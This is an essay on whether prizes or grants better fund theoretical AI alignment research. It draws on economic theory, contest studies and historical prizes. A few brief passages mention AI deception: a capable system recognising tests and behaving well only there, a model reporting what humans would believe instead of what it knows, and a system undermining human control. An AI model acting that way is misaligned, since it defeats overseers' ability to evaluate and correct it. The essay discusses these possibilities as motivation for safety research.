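# Prizes versus grants for producing theoretical results in AI alignment

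## What are prizes, grants and advance commitments, and what could they buy in alignment theory?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of its work is experimental, meaning that researchers train or test existing models and record what happens. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part, whose practitioners look for reasons beyond past observation to expect good behaviour. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, Irving and colleagues (2026) announce a nonprofit devoted to such work. They want principled grounds for confidence that alignment seen in training and testing will carry over to situations developers cannot control. Tests alone may not provide these grounds, because a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well only there.

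A sponsor can fund this research by subsidising its inputs, which economists call "push" funding, or by rewarding its outputs, which they call "pull" funding, as the economist Heidi Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes*. Grants, the usual form of push funding, pay researchers before they work, while prizes, a form of pull funding, promise payment for results. Prizes are much the smaller of the two. Williams cites a 2009 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey of one to two billion dollars for the whole prize sector, while US universities alone spent $55 billion on research that year.

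### Why a sponsor has to pay at all

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem about when a training method produces an honest model. One company can use the theorem without stopping others from using it. Economists call such a good non-rivalrous, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) gives this property as a basic reason why markets underfund research. Once the theorem is public, its discoverer also has no practical way to keep anyone from using it. Goods with both properties are called public goods, and markets tend to supply too little of them.

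The mathematician could try to sell the theorem before publishing it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave two reasons why this goes badly. The first buyer can copy the information at almost no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. And buyers cannot know what the information is worth until the seller discloses it, at which point they have it for free. Arrow also argued that even a successful sale would be wasteful. Passing on a theorem costs almost nothing, so any substantial price excludes people who could have used it, while a price of zero leaves the researcher unpaid. Grants and prizes both avoid this problem by paying the researcher without charging users.

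Patents, the usual remedy for inventors, offer little here. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, in the European Patent Office's *Part II*, excludes scientific theories and mathematical methods as such from patentable inventions. Nelson notes in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* that some basic results have been patented anyway, but he considers this a problem. He thinks such results belong in the public domain because they often make many later inventions possible, and nobody can predict which ones.

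AI companies want safe products and pay for alignment research, but a company that funds a public theorem bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals. Irving and colleagues argue that the companies' mainly empirical approach leaves promising theoretical routes untried. They have an interest in saying so, since they hope to raise $100 million to $150 million to pursue those routes themselves, but companies' limited incentive to fund public theorems also supports their argument.

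### Six ways to pay

A grant is money that a sponsor pays before the work is done, based on a proposal or a track record. A research contract also commits money before the result exists, but the sponsor is buying a product or service. Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, a federal agency uses a procurement contract to acquire property or services for the government's own use, and a grant to support a public purpose without expecting to be substantially involved in the work. Most alignment theory fits the description of a grant, because the sponsor wants the result to exist but does not need to own it.

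An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance for a stated result and pays only if someone delivers it. One example is the Wolfskehl prize, offered for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A contest has a deadline and pays the best entries, whether or not any of them solves the problem. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* section lets federal agencies run both kinds. Agencies may reward solutions to a "well-defined problem", but they may also use a competition to draw attention to neglected ideas or to get contestants to learn new skills, so a contest can be useful to its sponsor even if nobody solves the problem. The agency must announce beforehand how it will choose the winner, and it may not announce a prize until it has the money or a written commitment for it.

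A retroactive prize, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards finished work for which nobody had promised a specific reward. An advance commitment is a binding promise to pay later if a result meets set conditions, which can include what happens after delivery, such as whether anyone uses the result. In an advance market commitment, a version that has been tried for vaccines, the sponsor promises a price for each unit of a product. An inducement prize with legally committed money is close to an advance commitment. The practical difference is how long after delivery the sponsor decides whether the result qualifies for payment.

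The table compares the six by when the sponsor pays, who loses if the research fails, and what somebody has to judge.

| Instrument | When the sponsor pays | Who bears the risk of failure | What somebody must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | The sponsor | The people and the plan |
| Research contract | During the work or on delivery | The sponsor if it covers costs; the researcher if the price is fixed | The supplier first, then the work against the order |
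| Inducement prize | When someone delivers the stated result | The entrant | Whether the entry meets the statement |
| Contest | After the deadline | Entrants, for their time; the sponsor, if even the best entry is poor | Which entries are best |
| Retroactive prize | After the work, sometimes decades after | The researcher | What the finished work was worth |
| Advance commitment | When the conditions come true | The researcher, who also bears the risk that a good result misses the conditions | Which conditions to write, and later whether the result meets them |

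Every design in the table requires the sponsor to use judgement. A grant requires it to judge people, and an inducement prize requires it to judge the problem well enough to write it down. Williams reports an argument from her earlier work with Michael Kremer that practically every way of rewarding innovation leaves some discretion until after the work is done. The designs differ in how much discretion they leave and who holds it. A committee checking a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has very little, while one deciding which of forty essays most advanced the field has a great deal, and entrants have to trust its judgement.

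### What goes wrong when one pays for research

The economics of these instruments turns largely on three ideas, all of them visible in ordinary purchases.

Adverse selection arises when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. Used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer a price that suits an average car, so owners of good cars keep them and the cars on offer get worse. A research sponsor has a similar difficulty in telling able researchers from others before paying. An applicant who proposes to prove a hard theorem usually knows more than the sponsor about how good the idea is, and a weak plan can read much like a strong one. A prize reduces this problem by letting researchers decide whether to compete. Those who rate their own chances as poor tend to stay away, though overconfident people do not.

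Moral hazard is the difficulty of ensuring effort after paying. Arrow, who called it the "moral factor", used the example of fire insurance. An insurer will not cover a house for more than it is worth, because the owner would then gain from a fire. Even ordinary cover makes people somewhat less careful, and the insurer cannot easily tell bad luck from a decision by the insured. A grant has the same weakness because it insures the researcher against failure. If a mathematician spends two years on a conjecture and has nothing to show, the problem may have been too hard, or the mathematician may have spent the time on something else, and an outsider cannot tell which. Health insurers reduce the problem by covering only part of the bill. A sponsor can similarly pay part of the money at the start and the rest on results, but the researcher then bears more of the risk.

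Additionality is the share of the rewarded work that would not have happened without the money. A grant can go to a researcher who already had a salary and a plan, and a prize can go to somebody who already had a half-finished manuscript. Such work might have been completed anyway, so a long list of winners is weak evidence that a prize worked. Measuring additionality requires estimating what would have happened without the money, which Williams calls the fundamental problem in evaluating innovation prizes. She found very few studies that had made progress on it.

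### Four kinds of theoretical result

Some results are far easier to check than others, so what a sponsor can sensibly promise to pay for depends on the kind of result it wants.

The most familiar kind is a proof or refutation of a stated conjecture. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about the world but may use different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variables are sure to translate into the other's. This matters for alignment because people would like to state their goals in concepts that an AI system shares. For example, let X and Y be two long runs of tosses of one coin, and let the hidden variable Λ be the coin's bias. Λ is approximately a "natural latent" if X and Y reveal almost nothing about each other once Λ is known, and if either run alone reveals nearly as much about Λ as both together. In symbols, I(X;Y|Λ),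 I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X) are all small, where I measures shared information. A stricter, "deterministic" version requires that each run alone leave almost no uncertainty about Λ, meaning that H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) are small. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too, with an error not much larger.

They offered a small bounty for a proof, then published one of their own and closed the bounty. Alfred and Jeremy worked through that proof line by line, found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, and spent several more days making sure of it, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A grant from ARIA, a British government research funder, paid for Alfred's work on the problem. In 2026 Lorell, working with language models, produced a new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer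 checks every step. People need to read only the definitions and final statement of such a proof, to check that the theorem is the one they wanted.

Refutations can be even easier to check. Over the decades, mathematicians announced many proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and each contained a subtle error, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The counterexample that disproved the conjecture in July 2026 fitted into a very short social media post.

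A second kind of result is an algorithm that scores better on a stated measure. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC Prize Foundation and its ARC-AGI contests, set such a task in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Entrants receive the weights of a small random neural network and must estimate its average output as accurately as they can with limited computation. A computer does the scoring, but people still have to watch for cheating, and ARC warned entrants that its tool for counting computation is "definitely hackable". The score also doesn't capture everything ARC wants. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC sets aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that, at its own discretion, most improves understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque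 code, even though they may win on score.

A sponsor can also pay for a counterexample to a proposed method. ARC's 2022 prize concerned methods for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. A counterexample to such a method describes a model that would pass the proposed training but still report what a human would believe instead of what it knows. A judge can usually tell quickly whether the description is coherent. Whether it is realistic enough to rule out the method is a matter of opinion, and the judge and the person who proposed the method will often disagree.

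A new formal definition of a vague goal is the hardest result to check. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants something like this to be true of neural networks, whose good performance would otherwise be such a coincidence. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit acting on strings of 3n bits is called surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and if the strings were shuffled at random, each would give such an output with probability 2^(−n), so the chance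 that none of them does is about e^(−2^n), which is extremely small. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm that accepts every surprising circuit when given a suitable short hint, which serves as the explanation, while for 99% of random circuits no hint works.

No computer can certify that this conjecture is the right way to make Gowers's idea precise. ARC dropped an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, partly because a checker could do well by trying a few random inputs, without using any explanation. A sponsor who had offered money for settling that version might have paid for a result that had nothing to do with explanations. ARC suspects that the current version, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A prize for a proof could then go unclaimed forever even if the conjecture were true. The most anyone could deliver would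 be a checking algorithm that seems to work, and someone would have to judge whether it does.

### Unclear success and distant payoff

A sponsor who wants to pay by result is drawn towards stated conjectures and scored tasks because they are easy to check, but they may not be what the field most lacks. Irving and colleagues point out that research takes judgement about which theorems to prove, and suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. AI systems now prove hard theorems, so well-posed questions are easier to answer and the ability to pose them is the scarcer skill. If the sponsor writes the terms narrowly, it may have to pay for an entry that meets them but lacks the value it wanted (a false award), or refuse a valuable entry that does not fit. If it writes them loosely, entrants risk months of work on someone's subjective judgement.

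Even when a result clearly succeeds, its value may take years to show. ARC's scored contest concerns random networks, which have no practical use. ARC is betting that researchers can learn to estimate how these networks behave, then adapt the methods to each step of training, and eventually use them to check whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. An entry can be scored as soon as it is run, but its value depends on every later step, and some of those may fail. Irving and colleagues observe that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers build the largest models. A sponsor therefore has no record of theoretical results proving useful in practice, which makes it hard to predict which steps will succeed or to set a price.

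## When does economic theory favour a prize over a grant?

Whether economic theory favours a prize or a grant depends mostly on what the sponsor and the researchers know before the work begins. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts on this basis. *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) describes it as the first formal treatment of the question.

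As Williams summarises Wright's result, prizes and contracts beat patents when the sponsor and the researchers both know what a project will cost and what its result will be worth. A patent rewards its holder through a high price, which excludes some users, and economists call the value lost in this way deadweight loss. The taxes that fund prizes and contracts cause some too, but a tax spread over a whole economy usually causes less than a monopoly price in one market. Prizes and contracts may lose this advantage when researchers know more than the sponsor and the sponsor has to fix its terms before learning what they know. A firm that hopes for a patent will drop a product it expects few people to buy, whereas a sponsor offering a prize or a contract has to judge for itself what is worth paying for.

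Alignment theorists can rarely use patents, so their sponsors can't rely on a market to judge whether research is worth doing. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that a prize has many of a patent's advantages when the sponsor knows the value of the result beforehand, or defines it, as an army does when it orders a weapon. A sponsor that wants a stated conjecture settled is in roughly this position. If only one researcher is qualified, a prize equal to the full value of the result works very well, because the researcher then weighs costs against benefits exactly as the sponsor would. With several qualified researchers, the best scheme mixes fixed payments with prizes tailored to each of them. A simple prize also doesn't combine what different people know. One researcher may have good evidence that a problem is important while another could solve it cheaply, and the sponsor who sets the prize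 knows neither fact.

### Known needs and scarce ideas

Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, treat an innovation as an idea plus an investment in it. If the need is common knowledge and several people have ideas for meeting it, the sponsor can post a prize with a performance standard. If the idea is scarce, meaning that nobody had recognised the need until one person thought of it, the sponsor can hardly write a standard in advance, so it must set the reward afterwards or fund proposals that researchers bring to it. *Prizes, Patents and Technology Procurement* sorts cases similarly, by whether the buyer knows both its needs and the technology, only its needs, or neither.

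Both situations occur in alignment theory. Once Wentworth and Lorell had stated their conjecture about natural latents, anyone could try to prove it. Before ARC turned Gowers's remark about coincidences into a statement about circuits, no sponsor could have offered money for that statement. Contests can elicit some scarce ideas by leaving the goal open. Google's 2002 programming contest asked for a program that did something interesting with a library of web pages. The winner combined the pages with census address data so that people could search by area. Maurer and Scotchmer observe that any programmer could have built this, but Google lacked the idea.

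A prize also works only if researchers believe the sponsor will pay. Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish a value that both sides can observe from one that a court can verify. If the sponsor alone decides whether an entry is good enough, it can save money by refusing to pay, and researchers who foresee this won't enter. One remedy is for the sponsor to commit to paying one of the entrants. It then has no reason to choose anyone but the best, though it must pay even if the best entry is worthless.

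Maurer and Scotchmer think the sponsor could not avoid these problems by reimbursing whatever the research costs, because the relevant cost is the least that would have produced the result, and accounts do not show it. A researcher with an open expense account might claim trips to the beach as conference travel.

### Why grants work at all

A grant seems to invite the same abuse, since the researcher has the money whether or not any work follows. Maurer and Scotchmer's explanation is that researchers want the next grant. Suppose someone has λ fundable ideas a year on average, each of which costs c to carry out and earns a grant of ρ. Taking one grant and doing nothing saves c, but the sponsor then refuses all later applications. With a yearly discount rate of r, those later grants would have been worth (λ/r)(ρ − c) after costs. The researcher therefore does the work if

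c ≤ (λ/r)(ρ − c), which is the same as ρ ≥ c(1 + r/λ).

For example, if c is $50,000 and r is 10%, a researcher with one good idea every two years will work honestly for a grant of $60,000, while one with a good idea every twenty years would need $150,000. A sponsor that pays $60,000 and cuts off anyone who fails to deliver will thus keep the inventive researchers without measuring inventiveness.

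The argument holds only if projects are frequent and the sponsor can tell whether the grantee delivered. Maurer and Scotchmer accept that it has to change when honest researchers can fail, and that it does not apply to large projects that rarely succeed. If a researcher gets a grant to spend three years on a famous conjecture, even diligent work will probably fail, and there may be no second grant to lose. The case for a prize is stronger here, especially if the sponsor has never worked with the people who might solve the problem.

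### An illustration with numbers

The figures below are invented to show how the arguments interact, and they adapt the entry model that Maurer and Scotchmer take from Wright. A theorem is worth V = $10 million to a sponsor. One serious attempt costs c = $50,000 and succeeds with probability p = 0.05, independently of other attempts, and all attempts run at the same time. An extra attempt helps only if all the others fail, so the nth is worth making while

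Vp(1 − p)^(n−1) ≥ c.

The first attempt adds $500,000 of expected value, the 45th about $52,000 and the 46th slightly less than $50,000. The sponsor should therefore want 45 attempts, which together have a 90% chance of producing the theorem.

A grant-maker can simply fund 45 researchers for $2.25 million. A prize-giver has no direct control over the number. If successful entrants are equally likely to win a prize of P, people keep joining until the average expected winnings fall to the cost of an attempt:

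P[1 − (1 − p)^n]/n = c.

A prize of about $2.5 million draws 45 entrants. The sponsor pays it 90% of the time, so its expected cost is $2.25 million, the same as for the grants.

A prize equal to the theorem's full value of $10 million would draw about 200 entrants, who would spend about $50,000 each and so use up practically all of that value. Too many people enter because each newcomer mostly reduces the others' chances of winning. When 45 people are already working, a 46th raises the chance of a solution by half a percentage point, which is worth slightly less than $50,000 to the sponsor. But the newcomer has a one in 51 chance of winning $10 million, which is worth about $197,000. Paying the full value works well when only one researcher is qualified, but it causes wasteful duplication when anyone can enter.

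Now suppose that half of grant applicants have no chance of succeeding, and that the sponsor can't tell which half. To fund 45 able researchers, it must make about 90 grants, for $4.5 million. If it scaled back in response, it would make 64 grants, spend $3.2 million and accept an 80% chance of success. If researchers know their own ability, those with no chance won't enter for a prize, so its expected cost stays at $2.25 million. But risk makes the prize more expensive. An entrant spends $50,000 for about a one-in-fifty chance of winning $2.5 million, so expected winnings only equal costs, and few people would take that bet. If entrants want expected winnings 50% above their costs, the prize must rise to about $3.75 million, which raises its expected cost to about $3.4 million.

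| What the sponsor and the researchers are like | 45 able attempts through grants | 45 able attempts through a prize (expected payment) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor can identify able researchers; entrants accept an even bet | $2.25m | $2.25m |
| Sponsor can identify able researchers; entrants want 50% extra for risk | $2.25m | $3.4m |
| Half of applicants cannot succeed; researchers know who they are; entrants accept an even bet | $4.5m | $2.25m |
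| Half of applicants cannot succeed; researchers know who they are; entrants want 50% extra | $4.5m | $3.4m |
| Half of applicants cannot succeed; nobody knows who they are; entrants accept an even bet | $4.5m | $4.5m |

If u is the share of grants that are wasted, either because the grantee cannot succeed (adverse selection) or because an able grantee does no work (moral hazard), and s is the extra return that entrants want for bearing risk, a prize is cheaper when 1 + s is less than 1/(1 − u). With s at 50%, the prize is cheaper when more than a third of the grants are wasted.

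The last row shows how much of the prize's advantage comes from researchers knowing their own chances better than the sponsor does. Without that knowledge, people with no hope of winning enter alongside able ones, everyone's expected winnings fall, and the sponsor has to offer about $5 million to get 45 able entrants. A mathematician can plausibly judge their chances of proving a conjecture in a familiar area, but this is much less plausible in a new field where nobody has solved a comparable problem.

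Every prize figure in the table also assumes perfect judging, meaning that the sponsor always recognises a success and never pays for a failure. If the sponsor can make mistakes, researchers with no hope of succeeding have a reason to enter. A plausible-looking paper that costs $1,000 to write is worth submitting for a $2.5 million prize if it has a better than one in 2,500 chance of winning. Judging can be close to perfect for a computer-checked proof of a stated theorem, but not for a new definition of honesty.

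The sponsor of a prize must also know roughly how hard the problem is. Suppose it offers $2.5 million believing that p is 5%, when p is actually 2% and the researchers know it. A lone entrant would expect only to break even and a second would expect a loss, so the prize would draw at most one attempt. The sponsor should have offered about $4.6 million, which would have drawn 69 attempts, the best number at those odds. A grant-maker with the same mistaken belief would fund 45 people and still have a 60% chance of success. This is a serious argument for grants when nobody can estimate a problem's difficulty.

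### Duplication, risk and capital

The 45 attempts raise the chance of success to 90% only because they are independent. If they all relied on the same idea, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would remain 5%. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues more generally that running several projects on one problem need not be wasteful, because any of them may fail, but that researchers of similar ability working on similar projects tend to duplicate each other's successes.

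A grant-maker can choose 45 different approaches, while a prize-giver has to take whichever ones the entrants prefer. A prize may also fail to select the researcher with the lowest costs. In Maurer and Scotchmer's example, two researchers could compete for a $100 prize, one at a cost of $60 and the other at $70. If both entered, each would expect $50 and lose money, so only one enters, and it may be the more expensive one. With a prize of $150, both would enter, and the sponsor would get two attempts when one was enough.

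An auction can, in principle, identify the researcher with the lower costs. The sponsor asks two researchers how much value each could deliver beyond their costs, picks the one who gives the higher figure, and pays that researcher the value of the result minus the loser's figure. Suppose the result is worth $100 and the researchers' costs are $60 and $70, so their honest answers are $40 and $30. The first researcher wins, receives $70 and keeps $10 after costs. Neither gains by lying, because a lie can change the liar's own profit only by making them win at a loss or miss a profitable win. The scheme requires a result whose value everyone can verify, and Maurer and Scotchmer knew of no case where it had been used for research.

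Grants also let the sponsor change course. Researchers have pursued at least twenty approaches to nuclear fusion, most of them known since the early 1950s. When the Soviet design called the tokamak did well in the 1960s, public funders elsewhere moved money towards it, and by 1972 researchers outside the Soviet Union had completed or begun at least seventeen tokamaks. Maurer and Scotchmer cite this case in favour of public sponsorship because private competitors might have suppressed the evidence to protect their lead. Entrants for a prize can have the same reason for secrecy. In the illustration, a sponsor that funded researchers one at a time and stopped at the first success would spend only $0.9 million on average for the same 90% chance, though it might have to wait a long time.

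Entrants for a prize must pay for the work themselves until someone wins. Even a researcher who would accept the risk may not have $50,000 or be able to live for six months without a salary. If only 30 able people can afford to enter, no prize can attract more than 30 able entrants, and the chance of success falls from 90% to 79%. Outside investors could help, but they would have to tell able researchers from others, which the sponsor was trying to avoid having to do. Maurer and Scotchmer report that nine teams raced to make the first non-stop flight from New York to Paris in the 1920s. At least one failed to raise enough money, and the others spent a total of $400,000.

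Some people enter even though they expect to lose money. Karim Lakhani, who studies contests at Harvard Business School, told Xconomy (2009) that competitors usually spend far more than they can win back, because they also care about status, learning and fun. In the illustration, if taking part were worth $10,000 to each entrant, a prize of $2 million would draw the same 45 people. The sponsor pays less because entrants accept a lower expected payment, so the saving depends on finding enough people who enjoy the problem. They are probably easier to find for a puzzle with a public leaderboard than for two years of solitary work on a definition.

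### How many entrants should a contest admit?

The entry model assumes that an attempt takes a fixed amount of work, so researchers choose only whether to enter. In practice they also choose how hard to try, and their effort may depend on the number of rivals. In a common textbook model, each person's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. With a $100,000 prize and identical entrants, each puts in effort worth $25,000 if there are two entrants, $9,000 if there are ten, and $4,750 if there are twenty. Going from ten to twenty raises total effort only from $90,000 to $95,000 and nearly halves the effort behind each entry, which is bad for a sponsor that wants one excellent entry.

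Three well-known papers argue against open entry on similar grounds. Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995) recommends limiting the number of competitors so that each has more reason to invest. Fullerton and McAfee's *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (1999) and Che and Gale's *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003) find that the best number can be just two. Limiting entry also reduces the sponsor's judging costs.

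In Maurer and Scotchmer's simplified form of Che and Gale's contest, two researchers each name a price before starting work, and the sponsor later buys whichever result is the better deal. The sponsor only chooses which result to buy, so it never has to prove a result's quality to a court. Suppose that either researcher could with certainty produce a result worth $1 million at a cost of $200,000. If one always named the same price, the other would ask for slightly less, so each picks a price at random between $200,000 and $1 million and sometimes stays out. In equilibrium, each researcher's chance of staying out equals the cost divided by the value, or 20%. Both therefore stay out 4% of the time, leaving the sponsor with nothing, and both do the work 64% of the time, when one would have been enough. The rivalry that keeps the researchers' prices down also causes this duplication.

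Two entrants can be enough when work always succeeds, as in the two-person contest, because the sponsor's problem is then to get the work at a good price. The earlier illustration called for 45 because a single attempt there fails 95% of the time, however hard the researcher works. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, combine both considerations in one model, in which more entrants reduce everyone's effort but raise the chance that somebody finds an exceptional solution. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* later corrected mistakes in the theory and showed that some highly expert entrants may work harder as the number of entrants grows, because their best rival will probably be better and they have to do more to win.

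### Evidence from software contests

Whether extra entrants help or harm is thus partly an empirical question. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied it in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using contests on TopCoder, which runs programming competitions. Contestants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems, and a computer scored the programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the hundreds of contestants in each event into virtual rooms of at most 20. People in different rooms worked on the same problems but competed for prizes and rank mainly within their own room.

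Room sizes differed largely by accident, because contestants did not arrive in multiples of 20 and some registered contestants did not show up. The researchers could therefore compare larger and smaller groups on the same problem, adjusting for the skill ratings of those in each room. Their data covered 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem combinations from 2001 to 2007.

Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. The drop was almost the same in scores from before contestants could earn points by finding faults in each other's programs. Those challenges could have lowered scores in crowded rooms without anybody trying less, but they explain little of the drop. The top score in a room fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Larger rooms made the typical entry worse but made one outstanding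 entry more likely, and these effects roughly cancelled out for the winner.

The result depended on the kind of problem. TopCoder's designers labelled each problem with the areas of knowledge it drew on, such as geometry or graph theory. About half drew on a single area and had a fairly standard solution method. One of these asked how many overlapping playing cards could go into a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems that combined several areas were less predictable. Of the 338 people who opened one about basketball strategy, only 66 submitted a program, and 47 of those programs passed the tests.

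Each extra competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems in a single area, but raised it by an estimated 2.2 points on problems in several areas. The 7.65-point difference between these effects is statistically significant, but Boudreau and colleagues report no separate test of whether the gain itself differs from zero. Going from 15 to 20 competitors would lower the top score by about 27 points on a standard, single-area problem and raise it by about 11 on an uncertain, multi-area one, where top scores average 314. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that sponsors should reserve open entry for highly uncertain problems.

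Open problems in alignment theory are more uncertain than anything on TopCoder, where the designers already knew that a solution existed. That favours admitting many people, but the study is limited evidence for theory contests. Nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so the study can't show whether two entrants would have done better than fifteen. Effort meant how hard contestants concentrated during a fixed 75 minutes, whereas a theorist must decide whether to spend another month on a proof. Rivalry also lowered average scores in contests without cash prizes, which suggests that contestants were responding to rank and reputation as well as money. Most importantly, an extra entrant in a theory contest may use months of a scarce researcher's time, compared with little more than an hour on TopCoder, and scores do not measure that loss.

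Sponsors can reduce the loss by admitting many people to the cheap part of the work and few to the expensive part. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how the US Air Force asked the aircraft industry for ideas for a new fighter in 1981, drew up specifications from the best of them, and in 1986 chose two firms to compete further. NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts similarly gave grants of up to $75,000 to explore ideas for space propulsion, then up to $500,000 to validate them. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, give a theoretical reason for rewarding good early work with later work. When a sponsor can't verify research effort and doesn't know the cost of implementing an idea, the best scheme relies mainly on a follow-on contract that favours the innovator if the idea is valuable enough, with a cash prize as a supplement. A finished proof needs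 no such contract, but an alignment researcher with a promising definition or a partial result has more work to do, and a sponsor could use a small open contest to decide who gets a grant to continue.

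## Have prizes produced hard research outside AI?

Britain's reward for finding longitude at sea, probably the most famous inducement prize, owed much of its effect to grants. Early eighteenth-century sailors could measure how far north or south they were, but not how far east or west, and some ships hit rocks as a result. In 1714 Parliament promised £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree of a great circle, or 60 geographical miles. The reward rose to £15,000 for accuracy within 40 miles and £20,000 for accuracy within 30 (extract from the Act, Royal Museums Greenwich). The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea" (*Papers of the Board of Longitude*, Cambridge Digital Library).

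Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) explains that people already knew the main candidate methods for finding longitude. One needed a clock that kept the time of the home port throughout a voyage. Noon comes an hour later for every 15 degrees travelled west, so a sailor could find longitude by comparing the clock with local time. Another compared the moon's position with predictive tables. Isaac Newton called such ideas "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". Spain, France and the Dutch Republic had already offered rewards, without success.

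For a long time the British reward did no better. The commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, turned down over a hundred weak proposals before holding a formal meeting 23 years after the Act. Cambridge Digital Library reports that at their first recorded meeting, in July 1737, they gave the clockmaker John Harrison £250 after a trial of his sea clock on a voyage to Lisbon. Parliament had given them a small budget to develop promising ideas, and they kept funding Harrison for three decades. Works in Progress argues that these payments mattered far more than the headline sum. The astronomer Tobias Mayer, who greatly improved the lunar method, was born nine years after the Act and sent his results to Britain only because his friends kept urging him to.

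Harrison's fourth timekeeper eventually met the Act's standard, but he still struggled to get the money. The Board advanced him £2,500 and insisted on a second official trial, a voyage to Barbados in 1764. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the timekeeper's error after seven weeks was 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 geographical miles, within the 30 allowed for the top reward. In October 1765 the Board paid another £7,500, on condition that Harrison hand over all four timekeepers in trust for the public. He got the second half of the reward only in 1773, after appealing to King George III, and Parliament then rewrote the criteria.

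The Board had reason for its doubts. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, wanted more data on the timekeeper and knew from his own voyages that the lunar method was cheaper and better tested. One accurate clock also did not prove that other makers could copy it at an affordable price. Parliament had defined the required accuracy to the mile, but somebody still had to decide what counted as practicable and useful.

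*Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) examines a new dataset of marine chronometer inventors. It argues that the prize brought in key inventors and that the Board's progress payments helped to fund research. Many inventors also took out patents, which the Act allowed, and the paper credits these with encouraging disclosure. An earlier version with the same title (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of progress payments did not systematically affect either entry or patenting. Both findings can be true if the payments kept Harrison at work without attracting newcomers. A sponsor of alignment theory should not expect quite the same result, because theorists can rarely patent their work and a prize would have to motivate them without patents.

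### Cash and medals for farm machinery

A single case cannot show whether prizes usually work. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studied the contests for farm machinery that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Inventors submitted 15,032 entries and won 1,986 awards. The society usually announced a year ahead which machines it wanted and what cash or medals it would give. Its engineers then tested the entries, often on working farms, and the judges could withhold an award. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn because no entry worked well enough. A year later they gave it to the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick for an improved machine.

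Most of the prizes were too small to pay for the research. The cash averaged about a third of the price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winners did not recover their expenses. But winners could advertise the society's approval to buyers. Some modern contests also attract far more spending than the prize is worth. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams together spent over $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight.

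They measured the prizes' effect by tracking how the number of entries in each of twelve categories of machinery changed with the awards offered. Doubling the total cash was associated with 7% more entries, and each additional medal with 12% more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number while holding the average value constant was associated with 23% more entries, whereas raising the average value was associated with slightly fewer. Inventors apparently preferred a good chance of some award to a small chance of a large one.

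Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, since entries are not a direct measure of invention. The society might have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the years from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle that invention is unlikely to have followed by chance. In those years, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in its category, while doubling the cash was associated with less than 1% more. Each additional medal was also associated with 18% more patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that they were valuable.

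These results are encouraging but fragile. The positive finding rests on 17 years, and Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents over the whole century. If the society had mainly picked fast-moving fields, the link between prizes and patents should have been stronger outside the rotation years, but it was weaker. It may have been weaker because inventors needed the longer notice that the rotation gave them. The society also aimed some prizes at fields where British machinery lagged, such as harvesting, which could have hidden a real effect. The estimates for medals also become less certain after adjusting for cash prizes, partly because the society often offered both for the same kind of machine.

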